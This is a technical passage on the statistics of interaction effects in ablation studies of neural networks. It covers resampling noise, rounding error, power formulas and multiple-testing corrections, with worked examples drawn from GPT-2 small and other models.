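Resample ablation adds randomness to every run except the intact one. How much of it cancels in the interaction estimate depends on whether the joint run reuses the replacements from the two single ablations. Suppose the drops from ablating $A$ and $B$ each vary between replacement draws with a standard deviation of 0.5 and always add exactly, so the true interaction is zero. If the experimenter draws new replacements for every run, the estimate for one prompt contains two independent draws for $A$ and two for $B$, so its standard deviation is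 $\sqrt{4 \times 0.25} = 1.0$. If the joint run reuses the earlier replacements, the draws cancel and the estimate is exactly zero.

Whatever does not cancel acts as the fresh noise in the earlier variance formula, and averaging $K$ independent sets of draws per prompt divides its variance by $K$. With $n$ prompts, a variance of $V$ between prompts and a variance of $W$ from a single set of draws,

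$$\text{Var}[\hat I] = \frac{V + W/K}{n}.$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) splits the variance the same way for benchmark questions that a model answers several times. In its example, $W$ is twice $V$, so two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Extra draws help little once $W/K$ is small compared with $V$, but extra prompts reduce both parts.

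More draws also cannot make estimates from different kinds of replacement agree, because each kind defines a different interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that interactions scale with the distance between the clean and replacement activations, and become negligible when the model is nearly linear between the two. A distant replacement can therefore produce an interaction that a nearby one does not.

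*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an extreme case. The study used two-choice questions about capital cities to select 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Setting the neurons to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent. Replacing them with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because these neurons have nearly the same activation on every question.

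The rule for drawing replacements can also affect the result. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on features, which are directions in a network's activations that an auxiliary network has learned to pick out. The tests used 16 draws per feature. In GPT-2, the paper's "sharing" score for the 50 top-ranked features was 4.0 percent when the rule also replaced zero activations and 83.0 percent when it left them unchanged.

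### Gradient approximations

Ablating every component separately takes many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Attribution patching multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient of the metric at the clean activation. This assumes that the metric changes linearly between the clean and replacement activations. In Méloux and colleagues' data, gradient estimates of an edge's effect often had a standard deviation larger than their mean, while the standard deviation of the exact effects was about half their mean.

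The error is systematic, so repeating the calculation on the same prompt reproduces it exactly, and averaging over prompts removes it only if the errors happen to cancel. It can be large for attention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after the underlying score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.001, a rise of 6.9 in the score brings the weight to about 0.5, but extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives an increase of only 0.007.

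A common improvement, integrated gradients, moves the input from corrupted to clean in several steps and averages the slopes. Wu and colleagues argue that weighting the steps equally is a mistake, because an activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their method uses conductance, which multiplies the slope at each step by the activation's change in that step and adds up the results. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there, with slopes of 3 and 1. Integrated gradients give $\tfrac{1}{2}(3+1) = 2$, while conductance gives $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 = 3$.

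They also prove that when a metric is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches by the size of their true effects, while integrated gradients can get the order wrong. To test stability, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and searched for a circuit with each set. Circuits based on conductance overlapped at least as much as those based on integrated gradients and were about equally faithful to the full model. So some of the instability under resampling comes from the scoring method, not the network.

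A straight-line approximation cannot detect interactions, because it predicts that a joint effect equals the sum of the single effects and so gives every pair an interaction of exactly zero. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) corrected most of the error in a gradient map of main effects with one scaling factor, which raised the share of variance the map explained on new interventions from 0.818 to 0.960. Rescaling leaves the zero interactions at zero, so recovering them took second derivatives or runs that changed several components at once.

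Smaller interventions make the straight-line approximation more accurate, but they magnify other errors. Erramilli bounds the error in an effect per unit of intervention by three terms. The first comes from the network's curvature and grows with the intervention size $\varepsilon$. The second is any error left in the difference of outputs, divided by $\varepsilon$, and the third is sampling error. The trade-off is worse for interactions because, in a smooth network, a small main effect shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but a pair interaction shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Halving both interventions cuts the interaction to a quarter but doesn't make the rounding of the outputs any finer.

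### Rounding

Many researchers run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two to three significant digits. *FoAViS* (2026) explains that the values it can represent between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$ are $2^{e-7}$ apart. A logit between 16 and 32 can therefore change only in steps of 0.125.

Rounding such a logit to the nearest step changes it by at most 0.0625, which is negligible next to a value of 20. But subtracting two logits cancels the large part they share and keeps both rounding errors. A pair interaction combines four logit differences, and therefore eight rounded logits, so the final rounding alone can shift it by up to 0.5. If the eight errors are independent and spread evenly within a step, their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.10. With that much noise, an interaction of 1.2 would be easy to see on a single prompt, but one of 0.1 would not.

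*Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more drastic case. In Pythia-70M, the logits share an offset of about 1,061, but the top two typically differ by only 0.73. The offset doesn't affect the probabilities, but bfloat16 values of that size are 8 apart, so rounding loses the logits' order. In bfloat16, the model's average prediction loss rose from 4.55 to 6.68. With the same 16-bit weights but 32-bit arithmetic, it was 4.56.

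Rounding inside the network adds further error and makes a forward pass only nearly deterministic. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ after rounding. The order of addition depends on the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size, which is the number of prompts processed together. In the test of Qwen3-4B, increasing the batch size from one to eight changed the answer scores by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75.

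Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how changing the batch size affects the activations of three models. The activations typically changed by about 1 percent in bfloat16 and by about an eighth as much in float16, which has finer steps. In float32, the activations at the end of the prompt were almost always identical across batch sizes in two of the models and differed by less than one part in a million in the third. Software settings that make repeated runs identical did not remove the effect of batch size.

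Long answers amplify these differences, because one changed token affects every token after it. With bfloat16, a different batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1 percent of Khatri's prompts, and by the twentieth token a quarter of the answers had diverged. A metric that depends only on the logits right after the prompt avoids this amplification.

Rounding errors cancel in an interaction only if the runs share them. Ablation changes the numbers that the computer adds up, so it generally changes the rounding too. In *Finite Interaction Lens*, Fujisawa (2026) made the errors match in one layer of a vision-language model by computing the contribution of each single intervention once and reusing the stored result in the joint run. On artificial images, this cut the mean squared error of the interactions by 94.4 percent compared with rounding each joint run separately. In two sets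 of photographs the reduction was above 99 percent, although one image accounted for most of the gain in each set. Using more accurate arithmetic in every run is simpler, and it gave even lower overall error in about the same time.

Averaging over more prompts reduces rounding error only to the extent that the error varies randomly around zero. Khatri found no consistent drift between batch sizes, and noise of that kind averages out. But bfloat16 rounding can also err in one direction. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traces a training failure to additions inside attention whose rounding errors tended to be negative. Comparing two bfloat16 runs cannot reveal a bias that both share. As Fujisawa warns, a repeatable result can still be wrong, and checking it requires a more precise calculation.

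Suppose the per-prompt interaction has a standard deviation of 2.0 and rounding shifts its mean by 0.05. With 400 prompts, the standard error is 0.10, so the shift hardly matters. With 40,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.01, so the 95 percent interval will almost always miss the true value.

### Measuring every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz's main experiment shows how rounding limits what a researcher can detect even after measuring every subset. It used questions that require two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The right answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question. In this example, the simpler question's answer is Simba, and the metric was the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba". Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets,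 and the study measured them all, so the results contain no error from sampling subsets.

The experiment ran in bfloat16 because of limited memory. To estimate the numerical error, Yavuz remeasured 30 subsets per question with a different batch size and without reusing stored intermediate results. The largest discrepancies ranged from 0.125 to 0.5 logits across the three models. Every batch also included an unmodified run as a baseline, which removes any shift common to the whole batch. An interaction counted only if it exceeded both 5 percent of the full group's effect and three times the measured discrepancy. The second threshold can be as high as 1.5 logits.

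| Model | Questions | Pairs tested | Pairs above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 726 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 726 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 660 | 11 |

Large interactions were therefore rare in these groups, occurring in between 0.6 and 1.7 percent of pairs. The selection may have contributed to this, because it favoured neurons with strong individual effects and could miss neurons that matter only in combination.

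The neurons may still have interacted despite this result. When Yavuz predicted the effect of each subset from the sum of its single-neuron effects, the best-fitting slopes were 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83, so joint effects were typically about a fifth smaller than the sums. Many small negative interactions could produce this shortfall without any pair reaching the threshold. For example, if the 12 single effects summed to 8 logits and the joint effect were 6.4, pair interactions averaging only $-0.024$ logits across the 66 pairs could account for the entire difference. This average is far below the smallest discrepancy in the study, and Yavuz notes that the data cannot rule out interactions of this size.

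The capital-city experiment also ran in bfloat16 at first. The steps between bfloat16 values were too coarse to measure even the effects of single neurons, so Yavuz repeated the experiment in float32.

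## How many prompts each interaction order needs

Once rounding error is small, most of the remaining error comes from sampling prompts, and using more prompts reduces it. The number of prompts a study needs depends on the size of the interaction and how much it varies from prompt to prompt. The interaction order $k$ matters only because it affects these two quantities and because each prompt requires $2^k$ runs.

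### The power formula

Let $\delta$ be the true mean interaction and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the per-prompt interaction. With $n$ independent prompts, the estimate is roughly normally distributed around $\delta$ with a standard error of $\tau/\sqrt{n}$. At the 5 percent threshold, a researcher reports an interaction when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the estimate to clear that cut-off 80 percent of the time, the true value has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total. Setting $\delta = 2.80\,\tau/\sqrt{n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

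$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\text{threshold}} + z_{\text{power}})^2\, \tau^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \tau^2}{\delta^2} \approx 7.85\, \frac{\tau^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For 90 percent power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the multiplier rises to about 10.5. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses the same formula to compare two language models on shared questions, with $\tau$ as the standard deviation of the difference on each question. The formula also applies to interactions because it uses only one number per prompt, however many outputs went into that number.

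In an earlier example, $\tau$ was 2.0 and a study with 100 prompts detected a true interaction of 0.4 only about half the time. For 80 percent power, the formula gives $7.85 \times 4/0.16$, or 197 prompts. A pair needs four runs per prompt, so this is 788 runs. An interaction of 0.2 would need four times as many prompts. Solving the formula for $\delta$ gives the smallest interaction that a planned study can detect with 80 percent power, $2.80\,\tau/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.56 for 100 prompts.

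A study can find a significant result and still be too small to detect the effect reliably. In one of Kotawala's examples, two models differ by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions, which is just significant at $p = 0.049$. If the true gap were that size, a new test with the same number of questions would detect it only about half the time, and reaching 80 percent power would take about twice as many.

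It is also easy to get $\tau$ wrong. In another of Kotawala's examples, two models with accuracies of 65 and 60 percent and a correlation of 0.30 need 1,028 shared questions. Three of five common formulas and software tools give the sample size per group for independent samples. A user who multiplies that size by one minus the correlation gets only 515, because the calculation leaves out the second model's variance. A pair interaction combines four outputs, so if they are equally variable and equally correlated, counting the variance of only one makes the sample size four times too small. Computing the interaction on each prompt and taking the standard deviation of the results avoids this error.

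The $n$ in the formula counts independent prompts, and prompts that share a template are not independent. Neither are benchmark questions about the same passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports that for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, accounting for this grouping raised a standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The required sample size grows with the square of the standard error, so ignoring such grouping could make a study's sample too small by a factor of nine.

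The model's accuracy can also limit the number of usable prompts. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes patching experiments that kept a pair of prompts only if the model answered both correctly. The study first used 50 pairs per condition and later 100. Doubling the number changed the peak effects by a median of 0.010 on a probability scale, and the change was significant in 5 of 119 tests, about as many as chance would produce. Fifty pairs were enough for most of these single effects. An interaction between the same components has its own $\delta$ and $\tau$ and might need far more pairs.

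### The factor of 16

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect and has twice the standard error. The doubled standard error holds for independent noise when the main effect is an average over both states of the other factor. Under these assumptions, the interaction is a quarter as many standard errors from zero as the main effect. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, making up this factor of 4 takes $4^2 = 16$ times as many observations.

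The doubled standard error follows from the arithmetic of the design, but the halved effect is a guess about the world. In a follow-up to *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman works through cases with larger interactions. The table restates them for ablations, measured in logits:

| Drop from ablating $A$, $B$ intact | Drop from ablating $A$, $B$ ablated | Averaged main effect | Interaction | Runs needed, relative to the main effect |
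|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 16 times |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4 times |
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | Equal |

The last row is a perfect backup pair.

The argument extends to higher orders. With independent noise and a fixed total number of runs, the standard error doubles with each order, as derived earlier. An interaction of order $k$ that is as large as the main effect therefore needs $4^{k-1}$ times as many runs for the same power. If the effects also halve at each order, it needs $16^{k-1}$ times as many. For a main effect that needs 100 runs:

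| Order | Runs if all effects are equally large | Runs if effects halve at each order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 25,600 |
| 4 | 6,400 | 409,600 |

Both columns hold only for independent noise and for the effect sizes in their headings.

A post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, arrives at the numbers in the middle column for psychology experiments, which need 100, 400 and 1,600 participants for orders 1 to 3. It considers a study that finds an effect and a second study that tests whether a new condition removes it. If the condition removes the effect completely, the interaction is as large as the original effect, as it is for components in series. If the condition removes only 70 percent of the effect, the second study needs about 800 participants instead of 400.

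Evidence from neural networks does not support a single ratio between interactions and main effects. *Beyond Holistic Models* (2026) analyses design choices in neural networks that forecast time series. The main effects of these choices explained 27.3 percent of the variance in performance, and adding all 54 pairwise interaction terms raised this to 32.6 percent. More than half of these terms were statistically significant, so interactions were common but small in this case.

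*Structure is not mechanism* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in DNABERT-2, a transformer trained on DNA sequences. Ablating either of two rows of weights alone had a weak effect, but ablating both raised the model's loss by 2.04. On held-out interventions, an additive model explained 52 percent of the variance, and a model with pair terms explained 89 percent.

The size of an interaction also depends on how the researcher picked the components. Gong and colleagues found strong backup among their eleven heads, but the effects of eleven randomly chosen heads were approximately additive. A factor of 16 may therefore be too high for heads already suspected of backing each other up and far too low for two heads picked at random.

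### Exaggerated estimates and wrong signs

Suppose a study has 80 percent power to detect a main effect, which means the effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. An interaction half as large, with twice the standard error, is only 0.7 standard errors from zero, so the study has about 10 percent power to detect it.

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count, so if the true value is 0.7, every significant estimate is at least 2.8 times too large. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define two measures of the damage. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true size. The sign error rate is the share of significant estimates that point the wrong way. The table gives both for a study that uses the same total number of runs at each order,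 with independent noise and effects that halve each time:

| Order | True effect in standard errors | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 | Almost none |
| 2 | 0.7 | 11% | 3.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.175 | 5% | 13 | 31% |

At order 3, the test is positive only slightly more often than it would be if no interaction existed. Getting the sign of an interaction wrong is a serious mistake in ablation work, because it makes two components that back each other up look like two components in series.

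*The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) notes that the exaggeration ratio depends only on the ratio of the true effect to the standard error of its estimate. The values in the table would therefore be the same for any other kind of estimate where that ratio is the same. In that paper's example, a clinical trial with 13 percent power has an exaggeration ratio of about 2.9.

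Psychologists have long run studies in this range. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential journals and found a median power of 18 percent for interactions of a typical size. In its simulations, measuring the same participants under more than one condition, which is equivalent to reusing prompts across conditions, raised power by 75 percent without adding participants.

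Gelman and Carlin show how large the exaggeration can be, using a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter. The standard error was 3.3 points, and earlier research suggested a true difference well below one point. Even if the difference were a full point, a significant estimate from such a survey would be eight times too large on average and would have the wrong sign 19 percent of the time.

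These calculations require a guess at the true effect, and Gelman and Carlin insist that it come from outside the study. An estimate from the same data, or from a small pilot that looked promising, is probably inflated and would make the study appear more powerful than it is.

Some researchers doubt that calculating sign and magnitude errors helps with planning. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, is surprised by Gelman's remark that the calculations mainly have "rhetorical value", since the 2014 article recommends them both before and after data collection. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they do not help researchers design studies properly and proposes alternatives, such as reporting the smallest estimate that would have been significant. With a standard error of 0.2, that estimate is 0.39, and a reader who doubts that any pair interacts that strongly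 can tell that a significant estimate must be inflated.

Another option is to test whether an effect exceeds the smallest size that matters, rather than whether it differs from zero. This suits neural networks because their nonlinear layers make an interaction of exactly zero unlikely for most pairs, so with enough prompts nearly every pair would test as significantly different from zero. The stricter test requires more prompts. With $\tau = 2.0$ and a true interaction of 0.4, it takes 197 prompts to show that the interaction differs from zero, but 349 to show that it exceeds 0.1, because the margin shrinks to 0.3.

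### Measured interactions in GPT-2 small

The best evidence on how these formulas apply to ablated components comes from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who published confidence intervals for many interactions in GPT-2 small. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts for the task with Mary and John. Each pair had a normal sentence and a corrupted one with the same template but new names, none of them repeated. They ablated a head by inserting its activation from the corrupted sentence, and ran every combination of ablations on all 1,000 pairs.

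One experiment treated the 26 heads of the known circuit as one component and the other 118 heads as another. Ablating the circuit lowered the logit difference by $4.75 \pm 0.14$ (± gives half the width of the 95 percent interval), and ablating the other heads lowered it by $1.44 \pm 0.08$. The interaction was $-2.52 \pm 0.08$, larger in magnitude than the smaller main effect and more than half the size of the larger one.

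Each half-width equals $1.96\,\tau/\sqrt{1000}$, so multiplying it by 16.1 gives $\tau$, which measures how much the quantity varied between prompts. The last column of the table shows the number of prompts the power formula gives for these results. Single-digit values are only rough, because the normal approximation is poor for so few prompts and nobody could estimate $\tau$ from them.

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard deviation across prompts | Prompts for 80% power |
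|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating the circuit | $4.75 \pm 0.14$ | 2.3 | Fewer than 10 |
| Ablating the heads outside it | $1.44 \pm 0.08$ | 1.3 | Fewer than 10 |
| Interaction of the two groups | $-2.52 \pm 0.08$ | 1.3 | Fewer than 10 |
| Ablating backup head 10.2 alone | $0.052 \pm 0.024$ | 0.39 | About 440 |
| Interaction of head 10.2 with the three main name-copying heads | $0.260 \pm 0.015$ | 0.24 | Fewer than 10 |
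| Interaction of backup head 10.10 with the same three heads | $-0.015 \pm 0.016$ | 0.26 | About 2,300 |

(Head 10.2 is head 2 in layer 10, counting both from zero.)

The interaction of the two groups had a standard deviation of about 1.3, no larger than that of the smaller main effect and well below the circuit's 2.3. If the noise had been independent, the interaction would have been noisier than either. The smaller main effect needs six or seven prompts, so the factor of 16 would have suggested around 100 for the interaction, but the formula used for the main effect gives only two or three.

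Pairing explains much of the difference. The interaction is the drop from ablating all 144 heads ($3.68 \pm 0.15$), minus the drop for the circuit, minus the drop for the other heads. If these three drops had been measured on separate sets of 1,000 prompt pairs, their variances would have added, and the half-width for the interaction would have been $\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.14^2 + 0.08^2} = 0.22$ instead of 0.08. The drops must have risen and fallen together from prompt to prompt, so most of their variation cancelled. Matching that precision with separate sets would have taken about 7.6 times as many prompt pairs for each drop. Kotawala found that shared questions reduced the sample needed to compare two language models by a median factor of 2.15.

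Detecting head 10.2's interaction with the three main name-copying heads takes far fewer prompts than detecting its main effect. Ablating head 10.2 alone lowers the logit difference by only 0.05 on average, and this effect varies a lot across prompts. When the other three heads are already ablated, ablating it lowers the logit difference by 0.31. A researcher with 50 prompts would probably miss the main effect and almost certainly find the interaction. Researchers who screen components one at a time and test interactions only among those that pass could discard this head before measuring its interaction.

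Interactions between single heads were mostly smaller. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured 36 pairs in which one head passes information about the repeated name to another. All 36 were negative, as expected for components in series, and ranged from $-0.004$ to $-0.503$ with a median of about $-0.07$. Every 95 percent interval excluded zero and had a half-width of at most 0.032, so $\tau$ was at most about 0.52 for every pair.

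The strongest of these pairs would need fewer than 10 prompts for 80 percent power, while the weakest could need up to about 2,000. Applying $\tau = 0.5$ to every pair would instead give more than 120,000 prompts for an interaction of 0.004. The weakest pair varied very little between prompts, since its interval could exclude zero only if $\tau$ was below about 0.07. A pilot estimate of $\tau$ for one pair can therefore be badly wrong for another.

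The interaction of head 10.10 is the only one in the table whose interval includes zero. The interval runs from $-0.031$ to $0.001$, which leaves little room for a backup effect of any practical size. With 50 prompts and the same spread, the half-width would have been 0.07. The experiment would then have been unlikely to miss an interaction larger than 0.11, which is this head's main effect with the other heads intact, but it could easily have missed one of 0.05.

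The same study has a less favourable case from another task, in which GPT-2 small must complete a year with a later one. Under mean ablation, the interactions in six pairs of early MLP layers ranged in size from 0.039 to 0.391. The weakest, $-0.039 \pm 0.011$, would need about 160 prompts.

These figures come from a small model and describe components already known to be important. The intervals also ignore the grouping of prompts by template, so a claim about new templates would need wider intervals. Researchers cannot take typical interaction sizes from artificial benchmark models either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also examined 129 small transformers compiled from short programs. In 99 of them, the interaction between a component and the rest of the network was practically zero for every input tested.

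### When shared randomness does not cancel

In machine learning, "ablation" can also mean removing or changing a design choice and training the model again. The interaction between two such changes is the same difference of differences, but the noise comes from training. Each training run starts from a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, such as the initial weights. Using the same seed in all four conditions may remove very little of this noise, even though it resembles using the same prompt.

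Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, needed such interactions for a scheme that pays contributors to a shared project, including for earlier work that makes later improvements possible. They trained a small language model for five minutes per run and scored it by how well it predicted unseen text. Runs with the same settings had a pooled standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.038$ in that score. With $m$ independent runs in each of the four conditions, the standard error of an interaction is $2\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. They set an interaction of $h$ equal to 1.96 standard errors:

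$$m \ge \frac{4 \times 1.96^2\, \sigma^2}{h^2}.$$

For an interaction worth 1 percent of the baseline score, this gives 33 runs per condition, or 132 per pair.

A study of that size has only about 50 percent power. If the true interaction lies exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero, the estimate is as likely to fall below the cut-off as above it. Reaching 80 percent power requires replacing 1.96 with 2.80, which multiplies the number of runs by $(2.80/1.96)^2 \approx 2.04$, to about 270 for the pair.

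Zanolini and Le also tested the calculation. They chose two changes, halving the batch size and halving the depth setting, and trained ten new models in each condition with the same ten seeds. Before the first run, they predicted a positive interaction with an interval that excluded zero. Both main effects were clear, at 0.097 and 0.374. The estimated interaction was 0.071, but contrary to the prediction, its interval included zero, running from $-0.014$ to $0.155$.

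The standard error was 0.037, about 1.6 times what the formula gives for $\sigma = 0.038$. Zanolini and Le attribute the difference to unequal noise across the recipes. The standard deviation was 0.011 for the unchanged recipe, 0.035 and 0.045 for the recipes with a single change, and 0.112 for the recipe with both changes. A researcher who had measured the noise only in the unchanged recipe would have expected a standard error of 0.007.

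Their four standard deviations also show how little the shared seeds helped. Ten independent runs per condition would have given a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.011^2 + 0.035^2 + 0.045^2 + 0.112^2}{10}} \approx 0.040,$$

barely more than the 0.037 they obtained. A likely reason is that the same seed does not produce the same training run once the recipe changes. In this code, halving the depth setting also makes the network narrower, so even the initial weights are different. A prompt, by contrast, keeps its wording and difficulty when a researcher ablates a head in a finished model.

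Even if the true interaction was 0.071, the experiment had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting it. Reaching 80 percent power would take about 22 seeds, or 88 training runs, given the observed spread between seeds, and somewhat more if we allow for uncertainty in that spread.

### Planning a study of one pair and one triple

Suppose a researcher wants to test one pair of heads and one group of three in a trained model, each with 80 percent power and a 5 percent threshold. The smallest interactions of interest are 0.2 logits for the pair and 0.1 for the triple. A pilot run on 50 prompts gives $\tau = 0.5$ for the pair, close to the upper limit for the head pairs in GPT-2 small. With a pilot of this size, the estimate of $\tau$ is typically off by about 10 percent, and the estimate of the required number of prompts by about 20 percent. The pilot is much less useful for choosing $\delta$,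 for the reasons Gelman and Carlin give.

The triple's $\tau$ is harder to guess without a separate pilot. It may be no larger than the pair's if the components share most of their variation, but it will be $\sqrt{2}$ times the pair's if independent noise dominates, for example because the researcher draws new replacement activations for every run. The table covers both cases and adds a design that uses different prompts in every condition, assuming that the logit difference has a standard deviation of 2.0 across prompts.

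| Design | Pair, $\delta = 0.2$ | Triple, $\delta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prompts, $\tau = 0.5$ for both | 50 prompts, 200 runs | 197 prompts, 1,576 runs |
| Shared prompts, $\tau = 0.5$ and $0.71$ | 50 prompts, 200 runs | 393 prompts, 3,144 runs |
| Different prompts in every condition | 3,140 per condition, 12,560 runs | 25,120 per condition, 200,960 runs |

The triple needs about 16 times as many runs as the pair in the last two rows, as the rule for halving effects predicts, and about eight times as many in the first row. The design affects the number of runs more than the order does here, since a triple on shared prompts needs fewer runs than a pair on separate prompts.

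The researcher may need more prompts than this. If only 80 percent of the prompts pass a filter for correct answers, 197 usable prompts take about 247 candidates. If each template supplies 20 prompts whose interactions have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the variance is $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$ times as large, and so is the required number of prompts. Using one prompt from each of many templates avoids this increase. A search over many pairs also needs a stricter threshold than 1.96.

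The remaining risk is that the true interaction is smaller than planned. If the triple's interaction is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the study with 197 prompts has only 29 percent power. Significant estimates would average about 0.09, which a researcher could easily mistake for confirmation of the planned 0.1.

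## Testing thousands of pairs at once

The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. A researcher who tests every pair at the 5 percent threshold will get about 515 significant results on average even if no two heads interact. Testing every triple would give about 24,400.

The problem remains when some interactions are real. Suppose 200 pairs have a true interaction of 0.2 logits in either direction, the remaining 10,096 have none, and the per-prompt standard deviation is 0.5 for every pair. With 50 prompts, which is enough for 80 percent power on a single pair, the researcher will find about 160 of the real interactions and 505 false ones, so about three quarters of the findings will be wrong.

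### Stricter thresholds

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For all pairs this gives 0.05/10,296, or about 0.000005, so an estimate must lie at least 4.57 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive in the whole search, at or below 5 percent, however the tests are correlated.

Holm's version of the Bonferroni correction has the same guarantee and is slightly more lenient. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used it for eight ablation tests on directions in a model's activations, and all eight corrected p-values were 0.02 or lower. The correction reduces power only slightly with eight tests, but with 10,296 tests and 50 prompts, Bonferroni cuts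 the power to detect each real interaction in the example from 80 percent to 4 percent, so the researcher finds about eight of the 200.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. This is a weaker promise, and *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that researchers often prefer it for exploratory work because it is less conservative. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $j$ with $jq/m$, where $q$ is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept. Here it is for ten pairs and $q = 0.05$:

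| Rank | p-value | Cut-off | Below its cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.52 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.050 | No |

Rank 5 is the last rank that meets its cut-off, so the researcher reports the pairs at ranks 1 to 5, including the pair at rank 3, which missed its own cut-off. Bonferroni would keep two pairs, and an uncorrected test would keep six.

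If none of the ten pairs interacted, about $10 \times 0.024 = 0.24$ of them would have a p-value of 0.024 or less. Five pairs did, so the estimated share of false findings is 0.24/5, just under 5 percent.

In the example with 200 real interactions, the cut-off is about $p = 0.0008$, or 3.35 standard errors. With 110 prompts, the researcher finds about 160 real interactions and eight false ones. With the Bonferroni correction, the researcher would need 184 prompts for the same power.

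Some recent studies of model components correct their tests this way. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applied Benjamini-Hochberg to 18 combinations of model and intervention, of which 14 stayed significant. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), which includes head ablations in a model of gene activity, applied it to 95 p-values, of which 63 stayed significant. Both sets of tests are far smaller than the 10,296 head pairs. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, includes multiple-testing methods for validating circuits among those statisticians could still develop.

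### Correlated tests

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain technical sense. Tests of head pairs are not independent because they share measurements. For example, $I(AB)$ and $I(AC)$ both contain $Y(\emptyset)$ and $Y(A)$. If noise is independent between runs and the researcher reuses the same intact and single-ablation runs for every pair, the errors of two pairs that share a head have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation is 0.25 for two pairs with no head in common, because $Y(\emptyset)$ enters every interaction.

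Using the same prompts for every pair also introduces correlations, which can be negative. If $B$ takes over from $A$ on some prompts and $C$ takes over on others, $I(AB)$ will be high on the prompts where $I(AC)$ is low. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure is valid under any dependence, but it divides every cut-off by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$ when testing $m$ pairs. This divisor is 2.9 for the ten pairs in the table, only two of which would remain significant, and 9.8 for all head pairs.

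Correlation doesn't change the average of 515 chance findings, but it makes the number in any one study much less predictable. With independent noise in the measurements, the expected number falls to about 240 if the estimate of $Y(\emptyset)$ is exactly right. If that estimate is off by two standard errors, every estimated interaction shifts in the same direction and the expected number rises to about 1,380. So a researcher can't subtract 515 from the number of significant pairs and treat the rest as real.

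### Resampling the maximum

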